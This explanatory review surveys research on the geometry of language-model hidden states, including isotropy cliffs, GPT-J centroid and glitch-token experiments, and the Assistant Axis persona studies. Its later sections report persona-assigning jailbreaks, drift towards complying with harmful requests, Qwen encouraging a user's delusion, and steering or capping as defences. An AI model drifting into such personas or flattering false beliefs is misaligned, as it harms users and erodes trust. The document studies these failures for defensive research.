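Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1 in 2ᵈ. That is one in two on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

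Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a high-dimensional phase in the intermediate layers of language models, and they argue that the models encode complex linguistic relations in this phase. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), who cite this work in *Isotropy Cliffs*, also saw intrinsic dimension rise gradually and then fall across the layers of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

This peak counts against the idea that hidden states from different texts pass through a thin strand in the middle of the model. It does not rule out a general contraction, because the estimate uses only ratios of distances. A cloud that shrank evenly towards one point would still have the same estimated dimension.

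A high intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that a model is predicting well. Coskun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues on token geometry and next-token prediction, which found that intrinsic dimension was high where prediction loss was high. Razzhigaev and colleagues tracked six models during training, including Pythia-2.8B and four sizes of Bloom. The models' intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply at first and later declined while the models kept improving.

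### Two opposite profiles of anisotropy

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured the first principal component's share of the variance at every layer, using text from English Wikipedia. In decoders, which generate text, the share followed a bell-shaped curve across the layers, peaking in the middle. These models included GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B, Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion. The curve was much flatter in the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which represent text. The peak grew during the training of Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B and then stabilized.

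Coskun and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their IsoScores, which are higher when variance is spread more evenly across directions, rose from about 0.004 in early layers to about 0.012 in the middle. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, those scores correspond to variance spread evenly over about 17 directions and about 50 directions, respectively.

Massive activations, which occur at a few token positions in the middle layers of many decoders, could explain the difference. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed the share in batches of at least 4,096 hidden states. In a batch that size, a single vector 64 times as long as the others accounts for half the variance. Coskun and colleagues used only the last position of each prompt, which leaves out the first token and its extreme values. The two studies also used different texts and measures, so the explanation needs a direct test.

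If this is right, the bell-shaped curve describes a few unusual tokens. The ordinary hidden states would be most evenly spread at about the depth where the whole cloud looks most stretched.

### Isotropy cliffs

Coskun and colleagues studied prompts that end just before the model gives an answer letter. They used four multiple-choice benchmarks, four prompt formats, and zero, two or four worked examples, for 48 combinations per model. On average, the IsoScore rose through the early layers and then dropped suddenly between two neighbouring layers, a change they call an isotropy cliff.

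At the same point, hidden states began to cluster by answer. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the silhouette score in Qwen3-8B rose from 0.02 to 0.27 across the cliff. Applying the output step directly to the hidden states gave the correct answer 33 percent of the time before the cliff and 96 percent after it.

The correlations in the table are between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy, so negative values mean larger drops went with higher accuracy. The last column shows accuracy on the OpenBookQA benchmark before and after the researchers removed the ten leading principal components just after the cliff.

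| Model | Layers on either side of the cliff | Correlation | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26, 27 | −0.78 | 79% → 41% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14, 15 | −0.92 | 58% → 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23, 24 | −0.90 | 86% → 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16, 17 | −0.82 | 72% → 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 18, 19 | −0.92 | 69% → 35% |

Removing ten components at any of the three layers before the cliff cost at most 7 percentage points. Coskun and colleagues conclude that the cliff is causally important. But after the cliff, the leading components separate the answers, so removing them deletes the answer along with the anisotropy. Restoring isotropy while keeping the answers distinguishable would distinguish the two effects. In Qwen3-8B, the clusters re-formed about five layers later, which explains its small loss.

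The cliff also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the four benchmarks, the IsoScore rose or stayed level in 57 of 60 tests, and accuracy was between 14 and 52 percent. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect benchmark difficulty, since a model settles on an answer on easy benchmarks but often does not on hard ones.

The simplest interpretation is that the drop in isotropy is a by-product of selecting an answer. The hidden states separate into four groups, one for each answer letter, and a few tight clusters in a high-dimensional space always make the cloud less isotropic. The states converge on four regions rather than one.

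### Each hidden state and its own destination

Because ordinary text has no short list of answers, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared each hidden state with the final state it becomes. They ran 1,024 passages of web text, each 256 tokens long, through each of six models: Gemma-2B and 7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They recorded the hidden state at the last position after every block, and took the state after the last block, before the final normalization, as the passage's final state.

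Each passage has one final state, and the final states of the other 1,023 passages are its alternatives. An alternative counts as a rival at a given layer if it is closer to the current hidden state than the passage's own final state is.

These final states carry some information about predictions. In all six models, states that shared a most likely next token were closer together on average than states that didn't. Two final states' cosine distance correlated with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, with coefficients from 0.25 in Mistral-7B to 0.63 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

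From the first block onwards, hidden states were on average closer to their own final state than to the average alternative. But in five of the six models, through much of their depth, hundreds of alternatives per passage were closer by Euclidean distance than the hidden state's own final state.

Part of the early preference follows from the architecture, because a hidden state is one of the terms in the sum that becomes the final state. If all later updates were perpendicular to it, its cosine with the final state would equal the ratio of its length to the final state's length, which is always positive. The last input token also contributes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 percent of alternatives that ended in the same token were rivals after the first block by cosine distance, compared with 6 percent of those that ended in a different token. The average preference remained in this comparison in every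 model. Measured by cosine distance, it also remained when the researchers removed the direction of the input token's embedding.

#### Why rivals disappear quickly

The number of rivals generally fell with depth, sometimes very abruptly. Mudarisov and colleagues show that a gradual turn of the hidden state towards the final state can produce an abrupt drop. Suppose the alternatives point in random directions in D dimensions. Their cosines with the hidden state then have a standard deviation of about 1/√D. An alternative counts as a rival if its cosine exceeds that of the passage's own final state. For D = 4,096, the expected numbers of rivals are as follows.

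| Cosine with own final state | Expected rivals among 1,023 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 512 |
| 0.01 | 267 |
| 0.03 | 28 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 |

A hidden state can be far from its destination even when few other candidates are as close to it. At a cosine of 0.05, for example, there are probably no other candidates as close, but the state and its destination are still 87 degrees apart.

Real final states are less evenly spread than random directions. The researchers fitted several distributions to final states alone and used them to predict how many rivals hidden states from new documents would have by cosine distance. In Gemma-7B, predictions based on random directions were typically off by a factor of about 80, while those from a distribution fitted to the mean and the main directions of variation were off by a factor of only about 1.3. The shape of the cloud of final states strongly affects how fast rivals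 disappear.

#### Why the path is not straight

The number of rivals can fall even while new ones appear. Using cosine distance, Mudarisov and colleagues found alternatives entering the set of rivals as well as leaving it, most persistently in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A hidden state that moved straight towards its own final state could lose rivals, meaning other final states closer to it than its own, but could not gain any. The points equally far from two final states form a flat boundary between them, and a straight line towards one of these states can cross the boundary only once, onto that state's side. The same argument works for cosine distance, where the flat boundary passes through the origin.

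Each new rival therefore means that the path bent or doubled back. Measured by Euclidean distance, few new rivals appeared through most of the depth. This is consistent with a straight path but doesn't prove there was one. The counts also don't show that the model searches through a list of candidate outcomes, since an ordinary update can move a state closer to some alternatives and further from others.

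#### Why distance can stay flat

In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the Euclidean distance to the final state hardly changed while the direction improved. Let s be the length of the hidden state divided by that of its final state, and c the cosine between them. The squared distance, in units of the final state's squared length, is

s² + 1 − 2sc.

The squared distance from a hidden state to its destination is s² + 1 − 2sc, where s is the state's length as a fraction of the destination's and c is the cosine of the angle between them. If s = 0.2 and c = 0.1, this equals 0.04 + 1 − 0.04 = 1. If s = 0.8 and c = 0.4, it equals 0.64 + 1 − 0.64 = 1. The angle has shrunk from 84 to 66 degrees, but the distance is unchanged because the state has also become four times as long. Because of normalization, direction is a better measure of progress here than distance.

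### Whether the paths share a region

None of these studies found a layer at which ordinary hidden states from different texts gather in one place. Mudarisov and colleagues also measured the distance between the states of different passages at each layer, relative to the states' average length. The pattern across layers differed between models, with no common narrowing in the middle or at the end. The average cosine between passages was positive at every layer measured, so the states share a general direction. This is the familiar offset from the origin, which does not require the states to converge on a common point.

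The few tokens with massive activations have nearly the same hidden state in the middle layers, whatever the text. They are the clearest exception to the rule that hidden states end up in different places depending on what the model is about to predict. Convergence of all hidden states to a single point has so far been shown only in simplified models, and in most of those models the point depends on the text.

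## Experiments at the centroid of the token embeddings

The most direct way to explore a central region is to put a vector there and see what the model does with it. Matthew Watkins tried this in *Mapping the semantic void* (2023) with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The centroid is the average of the model's 50,257 token embeddings, each of which has 4,096 coordinates.

The idea came from an experiment on spelling. Watkins had found a direction in the embeddings that encodes a word's first letter, and he subtracted more and more of it from the embedding of "hatred". At first, GPT-J still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, but once he had subtracted enough, the definition became a person who is not a member of a particular group. Moving the embedding in random directions had the same effect.

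He then used random points instead of real words. He chose each point at a set distance from the centroid, inserted it into the model as if it were a token's embedding, and asked the model to define it. The prompt was "A typical definition of", followed by the artificial token in quotation marks and the start of an answer. He did this for 100 points at each of 112 distances.

| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
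|---|---|
| 0 | A person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | Members of groups and organizations |
| 1, where the real tokens lie | Mostly group members, with some power, states of being and abilities |
| 1.2 to 5 | Religious orders, royalty, holes, animals and, later, plants |
| 5 to 10 | The greatest variety, with many small, round or flat objects |
| Beyond 500 | Mostly members of a group with some common characteristic |

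Watkins tentatively suggested that these layers form a primitive "ontology", a basic inventory of what exists, arranged in shells around the centroid. The talk of membership and non-membership reminded him of set theory, and the lack of modern technology reminded him of a pre-modern worldview. He had no explanation and asked readers for one.

### Two shells from one offset

The token embeddings lie about 2 from the origin and about 1 from the centroid, and the centroid lies 1.718 from the origin. Watkins first pictured the tokens in a doughnut-shaped region where two thick shells meet, one around the origin and one around the centroid. His figures allow a simpler description, although the calculation is not in his post. Write each embedding as the centroid μ plus a remainder r. Its squared length is

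‖μ + r‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·r + ‖r‖².

The remainders average to zero, so the middle term does too. It is also small for a single token if the remainder is nearly perpendicular to μ, as most directions are in 4,096 dimensions. If the remainders have length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives a distance from the origin of √(1.718² + 1²), or about 1.99, close to the observed 2. A shared offset and roughly perpendicular remainders therefore produce both shells. They also imply an average cosine between tokens of about 2.95/3.95, or 0.75.

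In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins moved in a straight line from "radio" to "laundry", which lie 1.028 and 1.071 from the centroid. The midpoint was 0.751 from the centroid. It would have been 0.742 if the vectors from the centroid to the two tokens were exactly perpendicular, so the angle between them is about 89 degrees.

Readers of the first post had reached the same conclusion about the shells. One of them, leogao, showed that a single Gaussian cloud away from the origin produces both shells, and Carl Feynman added that the points would form a shell around any other reference point. Watkins accepted this and added a note to the post. However, the real cloud is not quite a round Gaussian. About 95 percent of the tokens lie within 0.1 of the typical distance from the centroid, which suggests that the distances have a standard deviation of about 0.05, compared with 0.011 for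 a round Gaussian cloud of that size.

Another reader, Dmitry Vaintrob, pointed out that dimension alone does not explain the size of the offset. If the embeddings were 50,257 random vectors of length 2, their average would be only about 0.009 from the origin.

A reader called DaemonicSigil proposed that the centroid lies towards meanings that a language has many words for. A hundred words for snow with similar embeddings, for example, would pull the average towards snow. This must be true to some extent, but the pull is weak. A hundred tokens that share a component of length 2 move an average over 50,257 tokens by only 0.004. An offset of 1.718 requires nearly every token to share that component.

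Another commenter mentioned a more mundane source, a bias in GPT-J's embedding step, which is a single learned vector that the model adds to every token's embedding. If the published embeddings already include this vector, it could account for most of the offset, and the centroid's position would then have little to do with what words mean.

### Why the definitions change with distance

Joseph Miller objected that *Mapping the semantic void* left out LayerNorm. GPT-J's blocks receive normalized copies of their input, so their output depends on the input's direction rather than its magnitude. This normalization, together with the offset, may explain much of the layering.

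A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the centroid's own direction. Moving a distance t from the centroid in a random direction therefore leads to a point whose angle from the centroid's direction has a tangent of about t/1.718. The angle is 16 degrees at a distance of 0.5, 30 degrees at 1, 71 degrees at 5 and 80 degrees at 10. Moving outwards gradually replaces the direction that all tokens share with a random one, and most of this change happens by a distance of 10. Up to that distance, the "shells" may be ranges of angle from the centroid's direction.

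Distance from the origin has no such effect, because scaling a vector from the origin doesn't change its direction. Consistent with this, Watkins found no coherent layers when he sampled points around the origin instead of the centroid, and the definitions were already varied at a distance of 0.05.

Further out, the direction is almost constant and only the length grows, so the first block receives nearly the same input at a distance of 500 as at 10,000. But length still matters to later blocks, because the same update rotates a long hidden state less than a short one. At a length of 500, an update of length 2 rotates the hidden state by only about 0.2 degrees. One commenter suggested that an early attention head normally marks the word to be defined by adding a small component to its hidden state. If that hidden state were extremely long, normalization would shrink the mark to almost nothing.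 Later heads would then be unable to locate the word, and the model would give a generic definition.

The definitions of "broccoli" are consistent with this. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins followed the ray from the centroid through the token's embedding, which is at a distance of about 1 from the centroid. Up to a distance of 0.5, GPT-J described members of groups, and just after that, a member of the British royal family. It described a vegetable or a plant from about 0.53 to 145, and groups again beyond that. "Transistor" kept a recognizable definition until about 126 and "trumpet" until about 227.

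At a distance of 94 on the broccoli ray, the centroid contributes only 0.03 percent of the vector's squared length, yet GPT-J still described a vegetable with a large head and a stalk. The model could evidently get the meaning from the rest of the vector, with hardly any of the shared offset in the normalized input. The other words in the prompt kept their ordinary embeddings, so the test does not show that the model could do without the offset everywhere.

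Rescaling every artificial embedding to a length of 2 before inserting it would separate the effects of angle and length. If the generic definitions at large distances then disappeared, that would mean length had caused them.

### The empty string

Watkins came to doubt that normalization mattered after trying a prompt with nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J defined this empty string as a person who is a member of a group, even though every token in the prompt had its normal embedding.

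In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), he extended the experiments to 16 base models (models not trained as chatbots) from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, OpenLLaMA, Mistral and StableLM families. The table paraphrases some of their most likely definitions, all of which describe "a person who is...".

| Model | Centroid | Empty string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Not a member of a particular group or class | Not a member of the clergy or a religious order |
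| GPT-J | A member of a group | A member of a group with a common trait |
| Pythia 160M | Both a member and not a member of a political party | A member of a group of people from different groups |
| Pythia 12B | A member of a group of people | Not a Mormon |

There were exceptions. Pythia 6.9B defined its centroid as a delicate piece of wood, bone or metal.

The empty-string results show that a model can produce this kind of definition without any vector at the centroid. They count against the idea that the centroid holds a special concept of group membership. A simpler explanation is that the models guess when the text between the quotation marks gives them nothing to define.

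The results do not justify Watkins's further conclusion that LayerNorm has no central role, because the same default answer can have several causes. An empty string contains no word, while normalization may prevent the model from using an extremely long embedding. Similar answers also do not show that the model represents the two cases in the same way internally.

The definitions depended most on the wording of the prompt near the centroid, the centre of the proposed ontology, which is another reason to doubt that the centroid has a meaning of its own. When Watkins began the prompt with "According to the dictionary" instead, about 90 percent of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "to be" or "to become". With the Oxford English Dictionary in the prompt, 95 percent were "to be" or "to have". Further out, the three prompts gave much more similar results.

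#### Similar answers from different models

The models agreed on some oddly specific definitions. Eight of the 16 used exactly the same words to define at least one artificial embedding as a person who is not a member of the Mormon church. Their token clouds differ greatly in size, with an average distance from the centroid of 0.17 in Mistral 7B and 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2, so the agreement can't depend on a particular distance. It more likely comes from the models' training text, which overlaps a good deal. GPT-J and Pythia, for example, were both trained on the Pile.

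Watkins's sampling method probably made the definitions look more specific. At low temperature, a model always or nearly always chooses the most likely next token. A commenter pointed out that this can produce a long phrase in which every word is an obvious continuation, even though the whole phrase is rare. For example, when Watkins gave the base version of GPT-4 the words "a person who is not a member of the Church" at a temperature of 0.5, more than 30 percent of the continuations named the Mormon church, and almost all the others named the Church of England. The commenter predicted that sampling at a temperature of 1 would give a more representative set.

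Another commenter tried to explain definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing", which appeared in several models. On this account, the model starts with a common pattern for definitions and then has to complete it with a condition. Its attention heads attend to the word being defined, but there is no information there, so they add nothing. Simple tendencies, such as repeating an earlier word, then determine the output. If this is right, blocking attention to the first "thing" should make the model finish with a sensible condition, as in "a person who is not a librarian".

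### A psychoanalytic reading

In February 2024, Watkins published *Phallocentricity in GPT-J's bizarre stratified ontology*. He had built a tree of the definitions GPT-J might give for the centroid by following every continuation with a probability above a cut-off. Most branches were vague, but one read "a man's penis", and he asked why the penis should have such a "primordial ontological role".

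The blog post *Breaking News* (2024) took up the suggestion and presented the result as a link between Freud's sexual theories and those of Jacques Lacan, who gave the phallus a symbolic role in language. On this reading, the most specific meaning at the centre of language is sexual, and experiments on larger models could test the claim.

A mathematician objected in the comments that Watkins had picked one path from a very large tree because it looked the most specific, and that the path had a low probability. There is also no good reason to treat the centroid as an average meaning. If parts of the vectors for "broccoli" and "sofa" cancel in a sum, it is unclear what we could conclude about vegetables or furniture.

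Watkins replied that the path's probability was about 0.000026, or one in 39,000, but that this was still orders of magnitude higher than that of the next most likely specific definition. He also reported that sexual themes were absent from the tree for the empty string, and that the phrase did not appear in the trees for points very far from the centroid. These comparisons leave open the possibility that something about GPT-J's centroid makes the phrase more likely. But Watkins decided which definitions counted as specific after seeing the tree, and the result comes from one model. As a less dramatic explanation, readers of the original post suggested that a model may associate vagueness with sex because people often use vague words as euphemisms for it.

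### Barely trained tokens

Some real tokens behave much like Watkins's artificial ones. He discovered them by accident while helping a colleague, Jessica Rumbelow, cluster GPT-J's token embeddings with k-means. The tokens closest to the centroids of many clusters were the same few strange strings, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "RandomRedditorWithNo". Rumbelow and Watkins described them in 2023, and they became known as glitch tokens. According to *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), ChatGPT identified "SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". When Watkins prompted a version of GPT-3 to repeat the string "StreamerBot", it output "You're a jerk".

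These tokens were close to so many cluster centroids because they were close to the overall centroid. Suppose a cluster's centroid is 0.3 from the overall centroid. An ordinary member of the cluster, at distance 1 from the overall centroid, is typically √(1 − 0.09), or about 0.95, from its own cluster's centroid. A token only 0.06 from the overall centroid, the smallest distance in GPT-J, is at most 0.36 from the cluster's centroid. Whatever its meaning, it is closer to that centroid than nearly all the cluster's own members are.

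*Mapping the semantic void* gives the common explanation that the glitch tokens near the centroid hardly occurred in the training text, so their embeddings stayed near their random starting points. This alone doesn't fit the geometry, because random starting points would be spread around the origin, at least about 1.7 from the final centroid, and no token is much further from it than 1.3. The bias in GPT-J's embedding step would account for the mismatch. If every embedding includes the same learned vector, the embedding of a token that training barely touched contains little else, so it ends up near the centroid. This does not explain why some other glitch tokens are unusually far from the centroid.

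Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out where such tokens should lie in other models, which depends on the matrix. In the unembedding matrix, the common enemies effect makes the rows of tokens that are never the correct prediction point in a similar direction, so the model can give them all very low scores. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and looked for other rows with a high cosine similarity to that average.

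In models with separate input and output embedding tables, a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs in the text. If weight decay applies to the whole input table, it shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens towards the origin. Without weight decay, they keep their starting values, which are usually small. Pythia applies weight decay only to the weights used in a given step, and its unused tokens have embeddings that are short but not near zero.

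The researchers checked this on OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data are public. The length of a token's input embedding and its position relative to the unused rows both correlated strongly with how often the token occurred in training. They then used repetitive prompts that should make a model reproduce a given token, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. They found 175 under-trained tokens among the 2 percent with the most suspicious embeddings, and only 191 when they tested all 49,575 tokens.

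*Fishing for Magikarp* found that between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary was severely under-trained in most of the models it examined. The main cause was a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different data from GPT-2, and 200 of its 999 suspicious tokens failed the test, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". In GPT-2 XL, 67 tokens failed, and "SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among them. Pythia's tokenizer was built from the same collection as its training text, and 14 tokens failed in Pythia 6.7B.

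A token embedding near the origin or the centroid can mean that the model has learned almost nothing about that token. Such tokens can also be found without using the centroid. When Land and Bartolo first subtracted the mean from the unembedding rows, the number of confirmed tokens rose slightly in some models and fell in others.

*MUTANT* (2025) used the same approach on small Llama-style models with tied embeddings, with dummy tokens added as the reference. A tokenizer that kept common multi-word phrases as single tokens produced far fewer potential glitch tokens than a standard one. Other detection methods do not rely on position. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens after which the model is most uncertain about the next token.

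*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports glitch tokens in current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It defines them much more broadly, as any tokens that the model fails to repeat or spell, or whose characters it fails to count. By this definition, 17 percent of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary are glitch tokens. This figure is not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can fail to count the characters in a familiar word.

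Tang and colleagues replaced each of these tokens with a sequence of smaller, normal tokens that spell the same string, without changing the models. This fixed 85 percent of the cases across ten models. In most cases, then, the models could handle the string, and the problem came from representing it as that single token.

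## The default assistant persona and conversational attractors

Another candidate for a centre is the state a model returns to by default, such as a chatbot's ordinary helpful manner. A base model has only learned to predict text, so it can continue the speech of any character. In post-training, developers train it on conversations and feedback until it speaks by default as one character, the helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the hidden states of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

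### A map of 275 characters

The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost, jester and leviathan. For each role, they combined five system prompts (instructions a model receives before the conversation) with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses. A second model classified each response as playing the role fully, playing it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it.

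They then averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all tokens in each role's responses. They averaged full and partial role-play separately, so one role could yield two vectors. Leaving out groups with fewer than ten responses left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

Next they subtracted the average role vector and computed principal components. Explaining 70 percent of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component by definition explains the most variance, so it must explain at least 17.5 percent in Gemma, 8.8 percent in Qwen and 3.7 percent in Llama.

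The first component ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles' positions along it were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second component differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, it ran from collective beings, such as swarms and hives, to individuals, such as teenagers. In Gemma, it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

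In 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the persona components explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in hidden states. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

### Middle or edge?

To locate the assistant, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses to the same questions with no role assigned. For each component, they placed the average of these responses on a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends are the two most extreme roles. The assistant was 0.03 from one end on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The assistant therefore lies near the edge of the cloud of roles along the direction that separates them most, and well inside it along the other nine.

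The Assistant Axis is the assistant's average hidden state minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. In the middle layer of each model, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71, an angle of less than 45 degrees. The axis alone would be poor evidence that the assistant lies at an edge, because an axis drawn from the average role to any single role, such as a pirate, would usually have that role near its far end. The first component is better evidence because the researchers computed it from the role vectors before projecting the assistant onto it.

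But the first component depends on the list of roles. The list includes many fantastical characters, which increases the variance between them and ordinary professional roles. Partial role-play may matter too. Qwen's 463 vectors come from at most 275 roles, so at least 188 roles appear twice, once for full role-play and once for partial role-play, in which the model plays along as an AI. The two versions differ mainly in how far the model has left its usual identity, which adds variance in that direction. However, the researchers found a similar first component when they repeated the analysis with 240 character traits. Traits such as calm and methodical were at one end, and traits such as flippant and mercurial were at the other.

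The assistant's position depends on which roles are included. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to global figures such as the president of the World Bank. The first principal component ran from small-scale to large-scale roles and explained 53 percent of the variance in Qwen3-8B and 42 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant was near the third level in Qwen and the fourth in Llama, and nearest the third in a larger model from each family. The small-to-large direction had a cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis of only 0.23 in Qwen3-8B and 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B. The list has no fantastical characters such as ghosts or leviathans, so the contrast between them and assistants no longer dominates.

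Centring has a similar effect, because the average role vector gives a ghost as much weight as a consultant. In a log of real chats, nearly every response would come from the assistant, so the mean would lie close to the assistant and far from the ghosts.

A result in *The Assistant Axis* shows how much the comparison set matters. When Lu and colleagues projected 912,000 responses onto the axis, the average assistant response fell at about the 25th percentile. They used that percentile as a lower limit in a later experiment, which suggests that they counted percentiles from the role-playing end. If so, about three quarters of the responses were closer to the assistant end than the average assistant response was. The roles supply only 330,000 responses, so the set presumably also includes responses to the trait prompts, many of which ask for a calm or methodical manner that the assistant already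 has to some degree.

The assistant is therefore at the edge along the first component of the original 275 roles, but this doesn't describe its place in the model's latent space as a whole.

### Pushing along the axis

Lu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their hidden states. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, Qwen's output in the role of a debugger gave its name as Qwen and described it as a language model. Steering it away from the assistant changed the identity in its output to Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and steering it further produced text about praying to "the god of the code".

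All three models adopted new identities more often under this steering. Qwen tended to adopt human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama adopted both equally often. Extreme steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering models towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a character willing to give them. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. The steered models usually avoided harmful answers by redirecting the request rather than refusing it.

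Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so the researchers also tried activation capping, which acts only when a hidden state h has drifted too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis and τ is the threshold. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the component of h along v is 6, nothing changes. If it is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise it to 5. Applying capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly half in its summary of the work.

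The main experiments compare steering along the axis with no steering, rather than with equally strong steering in other directions. They show that the axis affects behaviour, but they don't show how much its effect differs from that of other directions.

### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues fed the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's responses to its base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components of the two models had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, so the base model already distinguishes these characters in much the same way. The role vectors matched even more closely, with cosines above 0.99, but a shared offset could produce much of that agreement.

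This result does not show that the base model would adopt the assistant's manner by itself, because it was reading text that the post-trained model had written. In a second experiment, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B with axes from their post-trained versions and had them continue openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Post-training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model already represented, and to have added the identity of an AI.

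### Drift during conversations

To test whether models stay near the assistant persona, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, but moved well towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, whichever of three language models played the user.

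Drift matters because it is associated with worse behaviour. The further a model's first response was from the assistant persona, the more likely the model was to comply with a harmful request in the next turn, with a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 across the models tested. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen had hedged at first, but by then it was encouraging the belief. With capping, it responded cautiously to the same messages.

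Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models towards a particular region of persona space but "only loosely tethers them to it".

### What would make the assistant an attractor

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and return to after a disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which trajectories reach it.

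For example, if a number x changes to x/2 + 2 at each step, then starting from 10 it goes to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 and approaches 4. If someone then sets it to 0, it goes to 2, 3 and 3.5 and approaches 4 again, so 4 is an attractor. Under a rule that leaves x unchanged, x also stays at 4 if it starts there, but if someone moves it to 5, it stays at 5. Under a rule that copies x from an outside input, x stays at 4 only while the input is 4. A recording of x resting at 4 looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires disturbing x and then leaving it without interference for a period.

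Applying the definition of an attractor to a conversation takes some adjustment. The full state of a conversation is the text so far, which only grows, so it never returns to an earlier state. A claim about attractors therefore has to concern some summary of the state, such as the latest response's position on the Assistant Axis. The user's messages are treated as outside inputs.

The drift experiments suggest that these inputs matter more than any pull. The content of the user's latest message predicted the next response's position on the axis well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change from the previous response poorly (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the previous position. This behavior is closer to the copying rule than to x/2 + 2.

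They nevertheless see an "Assistant attractor" in one conversation. A jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, and its responses lay far from the assistant. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After several of these, Qwen's responses were back in the assistant's range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. But requests for explanations themselves keep a model near the assistant, so the user may have led it back. A cleaner test would follow the jailbreak with neutral messages, such as "go on", and check whether the model still returned.

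Long sessions offer further evidence against a strong pull. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found that some drifted substantially during long coding sessions, although coding had kept models from drifting in the shorter conversations. Compacting the earlier context did not reliably undo the drift. Inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's manner, but this return was again caused by an outside input.

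*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies an accident that comes closer to the required test. An agent's assigned persona disappeared from its system-level instructions but remained in the conversation, which removed one of the persona's normal supports without instructing the agent to behave differently. An agent could start talking about the persona again without acting as it, so the study treats the two separately.

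The assistant is clearly a default, the character a post-trained model produces when nothing in the text calls for another. Whether it is also an attractor remains open.

### Spiritual bliss

Self-play, in which two copies of a model talk to each other, is a better setting for finding attractors than a conversation with a user. No user intervenes, and each copy's message becomes the other's input.

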